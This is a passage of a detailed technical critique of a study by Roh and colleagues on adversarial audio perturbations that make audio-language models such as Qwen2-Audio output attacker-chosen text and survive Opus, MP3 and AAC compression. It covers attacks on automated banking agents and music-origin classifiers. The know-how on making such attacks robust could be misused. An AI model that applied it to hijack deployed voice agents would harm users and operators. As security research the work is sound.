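| Interviews, English (25) | Qwen2-Audio | 92.0% | 88.0% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 36.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Interviews, Mandarin (24) | Qwen2-Audio | 29.2% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.8% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
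| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Music, human-made (40) | Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.0% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Music, no copyright match (45) | Qwen2-Audio | 100.0% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 100.0% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
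| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 100.0% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Opus at 192 kbps, the mildest held-out channel, made almost no difference. In twelve of the fifteen task-model combinations, as many attacks succeeded as with no codec, and in each of the other three, one fewer succeeded.

MP3 is the more informative test. Roh and colleagues call the transfer from Opus to MP3 "nearly lossless", and the banking results for Qwen2.5-Omni support this. The attack succeeded on 82% of files with no codec and on 80% after MP3 at 64 kbps, a difference of one file. After Opus at the same bitrate, it succeeded on 76%, only two files fewer than after MP3.

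However, Qwen2.5-Omni on speech is the most favourable case. At 64 kbps, the attack was less successful after MP3 than after Opus in twelve of the fifteen combinations, and the average gap across all fifteen was about 6 percentage points. Some of the largest losses were on Audio Flamingo 3, where retention after MP3 was 55% on banking and 44% on English interviews. At 96 kbps and above, retention was about 86% or higher in every combination, and at 128 kbps MP3 trailed Opus by 2 points on average. "Nearly lossless" is therefore accurate for all three models at 96 kbps and above, and for some of them at 64 kbps as well.

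Success rates before compression vary much more than retention does. Switching the interviews from English to Mandarin cut uncompressed success on Qwen2-Audio from 92.0% to 29.2%. Roh and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when the carrier is in the same language as the model's English instructions. But seven Mandarin files worked uncompressed, and the success rate after MP3 at 128 kbps was still equivalent to seven files. Switching to Mandarin made working perturbations harder to find but not noticeably more fragile, at least at that bitrate.

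Roh and colleagues report an average success rate of 85.5% on Opus at "moderate bitrates", but this headline figure appears to leave out the Mandarin files. The plain average over the table at 128 kbps is 73% with the Mandarin rows and 85% without them.

### Where MP3 transfer stops

Roh and colleagues reported MP3 results below 64 kbps for only one combination, Qwen2-Audio on banking speech:

| Bitrate | Opus | MP3 |
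|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 0% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 0% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 8% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 74% |
| 96 kbps | 86% | 84% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 88% |

The attack's success rate fell from 74% after MP3 compression at 64 kbps to 8% at 32 kbps. After Opus compression at 32 kbps, half of the adversarial files still worked.

One possible reason is that the perturbation was partly fitted to Opus, because training passed the audio through Opus at 32 kbps many times and never through MP3. At high bitrates both codecs reproduce most of the sound, so a perturbation fitted to one loses little in the other. At low bitrates both discard a lot, and they may discard different parts of the sound.

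Another possible explanation is that MP3 does more damage than Opus at the same bitrate. *Codec Landscape*, the Opus project's own summary of listening tests, reports that Opus at 96 kbps beat an MP3 encoder at 136 kbps on stereo music. The table is at least consistent with this. The attack succeeded about as often after MP3 at 32 kbps as after Opus at 16 kbps, even though the attacker had trained on the latter. Much of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore just be the effect of heavier compression.

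Two experiments could separate these explanations, but Roh and colleagues ran neither. The first would match the codecs by how much they change the sound, as Aydemir and colleagues did for images with JPEG and JPEG2000. The second would optimise the perturbation through MP3 and test it on Opus. If the perturbation is fitted to its training codec, the advantage should then switch to MP3.

Bitrates can also make these tests seem harsher than they were. EnCodec's 24 kHz model is monophonic (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, 2022), so a 64 kbps file uses all its bits for one channel, as many as each channel gets in a 128 kbps stereo file. That is a fairly high bitrate for storing mono speech.

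The bitrate at which transfer stops also depends on the perturbation's size. With the smallest perturbations, the attack made Qwen2.5-Omni classify 60.0% of the music clips as human-made. That share fell to 22.5% after MP3 at 64 kbps and to 12.5% after Opus at 64 kbps, even though the attacker had trained on Opus at that bitrate. After MP3 at 96 kbps, it was still 57.5%. For these weaker perturbations, 64 kbps was too low with either codec, not just with the one held out of training.

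Target text length also seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. Roh and colleagues tested targets of 2 to 32 words on three music clips, with Qwen2-Audio as the model and Opus as the channel. Targets of up to eight words worked on all three clips at 24 kbps and above. Targets of 15 to 20 words worked less reliably, failing first at 16 kbps, and the attack collapsed at 32 words. A longer target gives the model more chances to produce a wrong word, so it probably leaves less margin for codec distortion. That would agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that speaker-recognition attacks survived codecs better when designed to achieve a large lead.

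### Repeating the attack with Mimi and DAC

If the durability depended on something peculiar to EnCodec, the attack should become fragile when built on another neural codec. Roh and colleagues repeated the copyright task on 19 clips with Mimi and DAC in place of EnCodec, again training through Opus and attacking Qwen2.5-Omni. DAC has the same frame rate as EnCodec, whose frames each cover about 13 ms of sound, but Mimi's frames each cover 80 ms, according to *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026).

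With no codec, the EnCodec version succeeded on all 19 clips. The Mimi and DAC versions each succeeded on only seven, or 36.8%, so retention gives a fairer comparison than the raw rates:

| Channel | EnCodec | Mimi | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 16 kbps | 37% | 57% | 0% |
| Opus 24 kbps | 58% | 100% | 29% |
| Opus 32 kbps | 63% | 129% | 29% |
| Opus 64 kbps | 95% | 100% | 86% |
| Opus 128 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
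| MP3 64 kbps | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| MP3 96 kbps | 100% | 114% | 100% |
| MP3 128 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mimi and DAC each started with seven successful clips, so one clip changes their percentages by about 14 points. Mimi's 129% means that nine clips worked after Opus at 32 kbps, two more than with no codec. The differences among the high percentages therefore mean little, but all three versions kept nearly all their successes after MP3 at 64 kbps and above, so transfer from Opus to MP3 is not unique to EnCodec.

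Roh and colleagues attribute the differences at low bitrates to properties of the codecs. But the perturbations also differed greatly in strength. On average, Mimi's perturbation had about four times the power of the music as Mimi reproduces it without an attack. The same ratio was about 1.3 for EnCodec and about 1/24 for DAC. The perturbations survived low bitrates in the same order, with Mimi's best and DAC's worst, so loudness alone could explain the pattern.

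The perturbation limits were meant to prevent this by covering a comparable share of each codec's normal range of latent values. But the paper's figures put the limit at about a fiftieth of the typical spread for EnCodec, 1.2 times the spread for DAC and four times the spread for Mimi, so either the limits were not comparable or one of the figures is wrong.

The low starting rates are also hard to interpret. Roh and colleagues attribute Mimi's to where they inserted the perturbation, which bypasses one of the codec's layers and loses information even without a perturbation. But DAC has no such loss and started from the same 36.8%. If the seven clips that worked were the easiest to attack, their perturbations may have had unusually large margins, making these versions of the attack look more durable than they would be at a higher success rate.

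### The cost in sound quality

These perturbations are far louder than Carlini and Wagner's. On banking speech, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 6.1 dB, meaning the original recording had about four times the power of the changes the attack made.

Roh and colleagues also measured PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), an algorithm that compares a processed recording with the original and predicts the average score listeners would give it, from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent. STOI, a similar measure of how intelligible the speech is, runs up to 1. This table gives all three for banking speech, averaged over the target models, next to the success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni:

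| Perturbation limit | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ | STOI | Success, no codec | Success, MP3 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 dB | 2.63 | 0.96 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 6.1 dB | 1.69 | 0.90 | 82% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3.7 dB | 1.33 | 0.85 | 90% | 88% |

A PESQ of about 1.7 is poor. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026), untouched speech scored 4.64, while speech with a faint perturbation scored 1.50 after MP3 at 8 kbps and 1.39 after Opus at 4.5 kbps. The banking recordings would therefore sound roughly as bad as speech compressed to a very low bitrate, though the two studies used different recordings.

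The true figure may be somewhat better, because the usual wideband version of PESQ contains an error. It passes sound to its loudness model at the wrong level, which lowers speech scores by 0.8 on average, according to a correction from the telecommunications body that standardised the measure (ITU, 2017). Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, found that none of the openly available programs included the correction, so they released one that did. It raised scores on their test sounds by 0.38 on average. If Roh and colleagues used one of the common programs, a corrected score would probably be between 2.1 and 2.5, which is still below the middle of the scale.

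A customer-service worker would notice something wrong with such a call but would still understand it. Roh and colleagues had in mind calls handled by an automated agent, with nobody listening who could notice the problem.

For Qwen2.5-Omni, a larger perturbation raised the success rate but not retention after MP3 at 64 kbps, which was already close to 100% at the smallest size. For Qwen2-Audio, success with no codec rose from 58% to 88% between the two smaller sizes, and retention rose from 69% to 84%.

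The changes to music were even louder. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 3.9 dB for the clips in the human-made task and 0.0 dB for those in the copyright task, where the changes had as much power as the music. Roh and colleagues write that the clips keep their genre character and would not sound obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but they report no listening test. The ratio can exaggerate audible damage because it counts any departure from the original waveform as noise, including inaudible shifts in timing. PESQ doesn't establish how audible the changes are either, since it was designed for speech.

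Roh and colleagues argue that the poor quality is unavoidable. They reason that a perturbation can survive a codec only in the parts of the signal the codec reproduces accurately, which are also the parts people hear best, so they expect that one with a PESQ near 4 would not survive. Their own DAC result makes this less certain. Those perturbations were quiet, with a PESQ of 3.16, and retained 86% to 100% of their success after MP3, although the files were music clips and only seven of them worked before MP3 compression. Loudness doesn't guarantee survival either, because equally loud perturbations optimised directly on the waveform did much worse on both Opus and MP3.

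### No transfer to other models

Roh and colleagues state that each model needed its own optimisation, but they give no figures for how their perturbations failed on the other two models. They suggest optimising against several models at once and leave that to later work. For now, an attacker needs the weights of the model that will receive the file.

This failure also suggests that the perturbations exploit features of one model's internal processing, using sound that both Opus and MP3 preserve. The perturbations are loud enough that the optimiser could have simply mixed an audible spoken command into the recording, which would also explain the MP3 results because MP3 preserves speech well. But all three models understand speech, so a command that one of them could hear should usually have affected the others too.

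## Does frequency placement explain survival under MP3?

Roh and colleagues use frequency to explain why attacks trained on Opus also survive MP3. Codecs store low frequencies more accurately than high ones, and EnCodec's decoder turns changes in its latent representation into mostly low-frequency sound. A latent attack would therefore put most of its perturbation in the low frequencies, which both codecs keep, and so survive MP3 after training only on Opus.

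To test this, they built a waveform attack that changes the samples directly, without EnCodec, but uses the same optimiser, number of steps and training through Opus as the latent attack. They also matched the loudness of the two perturbations to within 1 dB, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB. With banking speech as the carrier and Qwen2-Audio as the target, the waveform attack succeeded on 24% of files after Opus at 64 kbps, compared with 80% for the latent attack. After MP3 at the same bitrate, the rates were 22% and 74%.

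### Where each attack puts its energy

The latent attack put 88.4% of its perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, and the waveform attack put 70.1% there. Roh and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each perturbation before and after Opus in separate frequency regions. The similarity is 1 if the codec returns the same pattern and 0 if it returns an unrelated one. At 16 kbps, it was about 0.76 below 400 Hz and about 0.3 above 4 kHz, nearly the same for both attacks.

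If Opus had some special tolerance for sounds made with a neural codec, the latent perturbation should also have survived better within each region. It did not, so the two attacks seem to differ mainly in how they divide their energy between regions that Opus preserves well and regions it preserves badly. MP3 also uses most of its bits for low frequencies, so by the same reasoning the latent perturbation should survive MP3. But the similarity figures are for Opus only, and extending the argument to MP3 assumes that the two codecs favor similar frequencies.

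### Why EnCodec's decoder favours low frequencies

Roh and colleagues traced the low-frequency energy to EnCodec's decoder by computing its Jacobian, which shows how much each output sample changes when one latent number changes slightly. They computed it for three latent frames (384 numbers) and measured the frequencies of the resulting changes in the sound. All 128 latent dimensions had their greatest effect between about 1.8 and 2.5 kHz, and about 92% of the combined energy was below 4 kHz.

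As a control, Roh and colleagues made random changes to the latent representation with no adversarial aim. These produced almost exactly the same spectrum as the optimised perturbation, except that the optimised perturbation had 42% of its energy below 400 Hz, twice the share in the random changes. Their direct comparison with the waveform attack gives 33.2%, so the exact figure seems to depend on the recordings. They concluded that the decoder confines the energy to low frequencies whatever the attacker is optimising for, and that the adversarial loss then shifts it lower still.

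Images show a similar effect. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) made perturbations in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. On 100 images, the resulting changes were more concentrated at low frequencies than those from attacks on the pixels. The attack was designed to transfer across models, and it did. But low-frequency perturbations don't always transfer, since Roh and colleagues' perturbations did not work on other models.

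The random control adds less than it appears to. For small changes, a decoder is approximately linear, so its output changes by $\sum_i \delta_i J_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to latent number $i$ and $J_i$ is the sound that a unit change produces. If the $\delta_i$ are random and independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected energy in frequency band $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\|P_k \sum_i \delta_i J_i\Big\|^2\Big] = \sigma^2 \sum_i \|P_k J_i\|^2$$

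where $P_k$ keeps only that band. The right-hand side is the Jacobian spectrum, up to a constant. The two spectra therefore had to agree if the decoder was close to linear, and their agreement confirms the linearity more than it confirms any confinement.

The decoder makes low-frequency perturbations easy to find, but the formula also shows how an attacker could find others. The terms that mix one latent number with another average to zero only when the changes to those numbers are independent, and an optimiser chooses the changes together. It could pick a combination whose low-frequency parts cancel while the high-frequency parts add up. EnCodec must be able to produce some high frequencies, or it could not reproduce the hiss of an "s". The optimised perturbation had between 11% and 12% of its energy above 4 kHz, somewhat more than the 7% or 8% in the random changes.

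Roh and colleagues' account of this is inconsistent. To explain why the attack needs training through Opus, they write that a perturbation optimised without the codec spreads its energy across the full spectrum, including the high frequencies that Opus discards. That could not happen if the decoder confined every latent perturbation to low frequencies.

### How much could placement matter?

A rough calculation shows how much the difference in placement might be worth. Split the spectrum at 4 kHz, and let $p$ be the share of a perturbation's energy below that point. If the codec scales both parts by the same factor, the overall similarity is the energy-weighted average

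$$s = p\,s_{\text{low}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{high}}$$

With the figures for Opus at 16 kbps, this gives

$$s_{\text{latent}} = 0.884 \times 0.76 + 0.116 \times 0.3 \approx 0.71$$

$$s_{\text{waveform}} = 0.701 \times 0.76 + 0.299 \times 0.3 \approx 0.62$$

This is only an illustration. It applies the similarity measured below 400 Hz to everything below 4 kHz, and it ignores the latent attack's extra concentration at the lowest frequencies, which could widen the gap.

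Because success is all or nothing, a small difference in similarity could make the attack fail on many more files. We can estimate roughly how many from the latent attack's results at different loudness levels. A waveform attacker could make up for the lower similarity by raising the perturbation's volume by a factor of 0.71/0.62, or about 1.1 dB. When Roh and colleagues doubled the latent attack's limit from 0.5 to 1.0, the perturbation became about 2.4 dB louder on average, and success on Qwen2-Audio after Opus at 64 kbps rose from 48% to 80%. At that rate, 1.1 dB would raise success by about 15 percentage points, whereas the actual gap between the two attacks at 64 kbps was 56 points.

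Even 15 points is probably too high. The similarity figures come from 16 kbps, and Opus should preserve both regions better at 64 kbps, which would reduce the penalty for energy above 4 kHz. The estimated disadvantage is also about as large as the 1 dB tolerance in the loudness matching.

Frequency placement may matter even without a codec, because the attack resamples all sound to 16,000 samples a second before the model receives it, which removes everything above 8 kHz. Any energy that the waveform attack puts above 8 kHz counts towards its loudness but cannot influence the model. A codec that discards this energy does not weaken the attack, but the attack has less useful energy to start with. Roh and colleagues do not report how much of the 29.9% above 4 kHz lies above 8 kHz.

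### A gap that exists before compression does much

If compression caused most of the gap, the waveform attack should lose a larger share of its successes than the latent attack as the bitrate falls. This table shows success rates for both on the 50 banking files, with each rate as a percentage of the same attack's rate at 192 kbps in brackets:

| Channel | Latent attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
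| Opus 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| Opus 64 kbps | 80% (91%) | 24% (92%) |
| Opus 32 kbps | 50% (57%) | 16% (62%) |
| Opus 24 kbps | 44% (50%) | 18% (69%) |
| Opus 16 kbps | 10% (11%) | 2% (8%) |
| MP3 192 kbps | 90% | 22% |
| MP3 96 kbps | 84% (93%) | 22% (100%) |
| MP3 64 kbps | 74% (82%) | 22% (100%) |
| MP3 32 kbps | 8% (9%) | 10% (45%) |

On Opus, the two attacks declined at about the same pace. The waveform attack worked on only 13 files at 192 kbps, so one file changes its relative figures by about 8 points, and the differences between the columns mean little. On MP3, the waveform attack survived at least as well as the latent one. It worked on 11 files at both 192 and 64 kbps, while the latent attack dropped from 45 files to 37. At 32 kbps, the waveform attack still worked on 5 files and the latent attack on 4.

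The gap between the attacks was already 62 points after Opus at 192 kbps, which made none of the latent attack's successful examples fail. Most of the latent attack's advantage therefore seems to come from finding perturbations that work at this loudness, rather than from making them more durable.

Roh and colleagues conclude instead that "the perturbation domain alone drives codec robustness", because they changed only the domain and kept the training the same. Their comparison shows that the domain affects how often the attack succeeds after a codec, but not that it affects retention, because they give no success rate for the waveform attack without a codec. If that rate was also about 26%, the waveform attack was already weak, and Opus and MP3 at high bitrates barely reduced its success.

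The missing rate alone would not settle the question, because Opus may have weakened the attack during optimisation. Without Opus in training, a waveform attack might succeed on nearly every uncompressed file and then fail after compression. Carlini and Wagner's waveform attack reached every target on uncompressed speech, though against a much simpler model. Training through Opus would then force a compromise that works less often everywhere, and the low rate at 192 kbps would result from the need to survive lower bitrates. Poor gradients from the straight-through estimator could make the compromise worse, much as Chen and colleagues found on constant-bitrate codecs.

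This reply is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains the whole gap. Both attacks left Opus out of most optimisation steps. The waveform attack also had two and a half times as many numbers to adjust as the other attack, but no more steps, so it may not have finished improving. Training a waveform attack without Opus and testing it with no codec would show how much training with Opus lowered the success rate. If this attack also succeeded on only about a quarter of files, the codec could not be responsible for most of the gap.

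Comparing relative declines may also make the waveform attack look more durable than it is. The 13 files on which it worked may have been the easiest to attack, with unusually large margins. The latent attack worked on 44, including harder ones where it probably succeeded only narrowly. Comparing the two attacks only on files where both worked at 192 kbps would remove much of this bias, but Roh and colleagues report only totals.

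### What training through Opus contributed

Roh and colleagues also ran the latent attack without EoT, optimising only for uncompressed sound. They did this on the 40 clips of the human-made music task, with Qwen2-Audio as the target:

| Channel | Trained through Opus | Not trained through Opus |
|---|---|---|
| No codec | 97.5% | 100% |
| Opus 32 kbps | 60.0% | 0% |
| Opus 24 kbps | 40.0% | 0% |
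| Opus 16 kbps | 17.5% | 0% |

With Opus training, the latent attack succeeded on one fewer uncompressed clip, but some of its examples survived at 32 kbps and below, where none had survived without that training. Both versions of the attack operated in EnCodec's latent space, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the domain alone gives robustness. The waveform attack, which was trained through Opus but didn't use EnCodec, succeeded on 16% of banking files at 32 kbps, although banking was harder than music for the latent attack even without compression.

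The result also shows that the decoder alone does not explain survival. Both versions used the same decoder and so had the same tendency towards low frequencies, but only the one trained with Opus survived heavy compression. Perhaps the Opus training moved the energy below 400 Hz. Roh and colleagues credit the adversarial loss, but they compared the finished attack with random changes, which used neither the adversarial loss nor Opus training. Measuring the spectrum of the version without Opus training would separate the two effects. Opus training might also have helped without moving energy between frequencies, for example by making the target sentence more likely relative to other replies.

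Some of the transfer to MP3 at high bitrates may need no codec training. Roh and colleagues write that leaving out Opus training also lowers success on held-out codecs, but their one example is AAC-LC at 64 kbps, where success fell from 47.5% to 15%. They don't discuss a figure for MP3. A larger fall on MP3 would have been a more striking example, so the loss there was probably smaller. That would fit the waveform results, since MP3 at 64 kbps and above seems to remove little that either attack depends on.

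It is less obvious why the waveform attack left nearly 30% of its energy above 4 kHz after training through Opus, because optimising through a codec can move a perturbation to frequencies the codec is more likely to preserve. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) trained image perturbations through JPEG to stop people using photographs to make deepfakes, and found that the perturbations' energy was concentrated at low and middle frequencies. Their structure remained after JPEG compression at quality 75 and even 50.

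The straight-through estimator may explain part of the waveform attack's disadvantage, because its gradients ignore what Opus removes. Suppose a high-frequency change would help the attack if it reached the model, but Opus removes it. The gradient still points towards that change at every step, so the optimiser keeps adding energy that never reaches the model, until the perturbation hits its size limit. An attack through EnCodec's decoder wastes less energy this way, because the decoder responds weakly at high frequencies. If so, a waveform attack with better gradients might close some of the gap.

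### Evidence from images

Latent and waveform attacks differ in more than frequency. A latent perturbation has lower frequencies, but it also has fewer adjustable numbers and a different size limit, and the decoder shapes it to resemble natural sound. An experiment on frequency alone would keep the attack the same and filter its perturbation, as researchers have done for images.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) suggested that low-frequency changes would get past defences that clean up a picture before classifying it, because denoising rarely alters low frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this on the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence preprocessed the picture before passing it to a group of classifiers. One used a trained denoiser, another randomly resized and padded the picture,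 a third sheared, shifted, zoomed and rotated it, and the last applied median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it.

They placed each preprocessor in front of the same classifier, which its developers had trained partly on adversarial examples. They optimised perturbations against that classifier with no preprocessor and then tested them with each preprocessor in place, so the preprocessors were held-out channels.

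They used a cosine transform to restrict the perturbation to chosen frequencies. One version kept a block of the lowest frequencies, and others kept the same number of components from the middle of the spectrum, from the top, or at random. A typical setting kept 18.3% of all components. Only the low-frequency restriction made the attack more effective, whereas all the restrictions should have done so if a smaller search space were enough. This result is also relevant to Roh and colleagues' comparison, because their latent attack had fewer numbers to adjust too.

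When Sharma and colleagues ran ten steps of an untargeted attack with no preprocessor, the low-frequency and unrestricted versions succeeded about equally often. With the preprocessors in place, the low-frequency version succeeded far more often. Against the denoiser that had won the competition, the low-frequency version succeeded as often as with no preprocessor, so its retention was 100%. Because the two versions started from similar success rates, these results are much better evidence that low frequencies help a perturbation survive than anything in the audio comparison.

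However, the low-frequency version did worse than the unrestricted one against a classifier with ordinary training and no preprocessor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures only 32 pixels square, restricting the attack to the lowest 4 by 4 block of components cut its success against an adversarially trained classifier from 54.6% to 26.5%. On the larger pictures, Sharma and colleagues found that the low-frequency perturbations were visible at the competition's size limit. Roh and colleagues' attack similarly produced audible distortion.

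The preprocessors also differ from a codec. Smoothing and denoising mainly remove fine detail, so a perturbation without fine detail is more likely to survive them. MP3 at 64 kbps removes much less, and what it removes depends on the sound. The image result makes it more likely that low frequencies help under heavy compression, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect at bitrates where the codec already reproduces the sound accurately.

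### Which frequencies does the model use?

A perturbation can survive a channel intact and still fail if the model is insensitive to the perturbation's frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured image classifiers' sensitivity to each frequency by adding one wave pattern at a time to images, always with the same energy, and recording the error rate. Ordinary classifiers were sensitive to every frequency except the very lowest. Adversarial training made them much more robust to high frequencies but slightly less robust to the lowest ones, which helps explain why low-frequency attacks worked so well against Sharma and colleagues' adversarially trained target.

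Ordinary attacks on these classifiers spread their energy fairly evenly across frequencies. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the perturbations look high-frequency by comparison. Yin and colleagues point out that removing high frequencies still would not make a classifier robust, because an attacker could easily find errors at low frequencies. They say this is why we should not expect JPEG to stop an adaptive attack.

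Later work found that the pattern varies with the data. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a classifier's output. These were mostly high for ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but low to middle for those trained on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues argue that researchers came to think of adversarial examples as high-frequency noise partly because blurring and JPEG seemed to work as defences, mostly in tests on CIFAR-10. This weakens Aydemir and colleagues' explanation of their JPEG2000 results, that compression helps by removing high frequencies.

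Which frequencies are most effective also depends on the model's design. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial images were more effective against convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, while the low and middle frequencies were more effective against transformers, which compare patches from across the whole picture. In vision-language models, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found little difference between attacks restricted to low frequencies, which succeeded 79% of the time, and attacks restricted to high frequencies, which succeeded 82% of the time.

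An attacker therefore needs frequencies that the channel preserves and the model uses. In speech, the range below 4 kHz meets both conditions. People need it to understand what is said, so codecs preserve it, and models that transcribe or answer speech have to rely on it too. Waveform attacks can use this range as well as latent attacks can. Even the waveform attack in Roh and colleagues' comparison had 70% of its energy there, which may be why MP3 weakened it so little.

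Two disturbances with the same frequency content may still have different effects. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the change that fog makes to a picture, and trained a classifier on images with this noise added. If frequency content determined the effect, this training should have improved accuracy on foggy pictures. Instead, accuracy fell at every level of fog, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest, although the classifier had become more robust to individual low-frequency patterns. Fog and the noise differ in how their waves line up to form shapes, which neither an average spectrum nor the energy shares that Roh and colleagues compared records. A waveform attack filtered to have the latent attack's spectrum might still succeed less often, and the difference would show how much of the latent attack's advantage comes from something other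 than frequency.

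## AAC, where the same perturbation often failed

Roh and colleagues also tested their Opus-trained files on AAC-LC, the other held-out codec. AAC-LC is designed much like MP3, and in Chen and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests the two codecs stopped attacks about equally often. Here AAC-LC stopped far more. These are the success rates at the middle perturbation size:

| Task | Model | No codec | AAC 64 kbps | AAC 96 kbps | AAC 128 kbps | AAC 192 kbps |
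|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (50) | Qwen2-Audio | 88.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.0% | 54.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Interviews, English (25) | Qwen2-Audio | 92.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 84.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 36.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
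| Interviews, Mandarin (24) | Qwen2-Audio | 29.2% | 4.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 20.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Music, human-made (40) | Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.0% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 97.5% | 22.5% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
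| Music, no copyright match (45) | Qwen2-Audio | 100.0% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 100.0% | 55.6% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 100.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

On banking speech, the attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded for 44 files with no codec, 42 after MP3 at 96 kbps, and only one after AAC, regardless of the AAC bitrate. On Audio Flamingo 3, AAC reduced the number of successes from 22 to zero. But on music, the attack succeeded for at least 60% of files on every model with AAC at 96 kbps or higher.

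On banking speech, making the perturbation larger helped for only one of the models. At the largest size, success after AAC rose to between 80% and 86% on Qwen2.5-Omni but stayed at 0% on Audio Flamingo 3. The attack on Qwen2-Audio succeeded 92% of the time with no codec and 94% after MP3 at 128 kbps, but 0% after AAC at every bitrate. The waveform attack on Qwen2-Audio had worked on 22% to 24% of files after MP3 at 64 kbps and above, but it also dropped to 0% after AAC.

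Roh and colleagues attribute this to the carrier, arguing that music protects the perturbation better than speech does. That holds for Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, but on Qwen2.5-Omni, English interviews retained at least 90% of their success, while the human-made music task retained 45% to 68%, less than banking speech at every bitrate. So AAC does not destroy every perturbation added to English speech, and any explanation has to account for differences between models as well as carriers.

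### Does music protect the perturbation?

Roh and colleagues found that the share of a perturbation's energy below 400 Hz was 1.4 times as large for music as for speech. The shares above 4 kHz were nearly equal, at about 12%. They reason that the bass in music raises AAC's masking threshold at low frequencies, and that the codec preserves anything below that threshold. Speech lacks this broad bass, so the optimiser has to put more of the perturbation between 400 Hz and 4 kHz, where they say AAC rounds it away.

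Physics Today's *The perceptual basis for audio compression* explains that listeners do not notice when a weak component close to a strong one disappears. Encoders therefore round masked sound more coarsely, which should make a perturbation hidden under loud bass easier to lose, contrary to this account.

The carrier might still matter for a simpler reason. These perturbations are too loud for any carrier to mask, with about a quarter of the carrier's power on banking speech and as much power as the music in the copyright task. The encoder receives only the mixture, so it treats a loud perturbation as part of the sound to preserve. If AAC reproduces bass more accurately than the middle frequencies, perturbations with more bass would survive better. But a 1.4-fold difference in one part of the spectrum seems too small to explain why attacks on Qwen2-Audio kept about 85% of their successes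 on one music task and 2% on banking.

A lack of bass also makes it hard to explain why the Mandarin interviews survived AAC more often than the English ones, since both sets are speech with the same kind of target. On Qwen2-Audio, seven Mandarin files worked with no codec and five worked after AAC at 96 kbps and above. For the English interviews, 23 worked with no codec and only two worked after AAC at the same bitrates. If all the files that survived AAC had also worked uncompressed, a difference this strongly in favour of Mandarin would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The pattern was similar on Audio Flamingo 3, where three Mandarin files and no English ones worked after AAC at 192 kbps.

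The Mandarin recordings may have had more background noise or a different bandwidth, or the few that could be attacked may have had unusually large margins. Margins alone are not a convincing explanation, since the English attacks had enough margin to survive MP3.

### The encoder-drift ratio

To explain the difference between models, Roh and colleagues looked at each model's audio encoder, the network that turns sound into features for the language model. (It is unrelated to the encoder in a codec.) They compared how far AAC moved these features with how far the attack had moved them:

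$$R = \frac{\|h_M(\mathrm{AAC}_b(x_{\text{atk}})) - h_M(x_{\text{atk}})\|}{\|h_M(x_{\text{atk}}) - h_M(x_{\text{clean}})\|}$$

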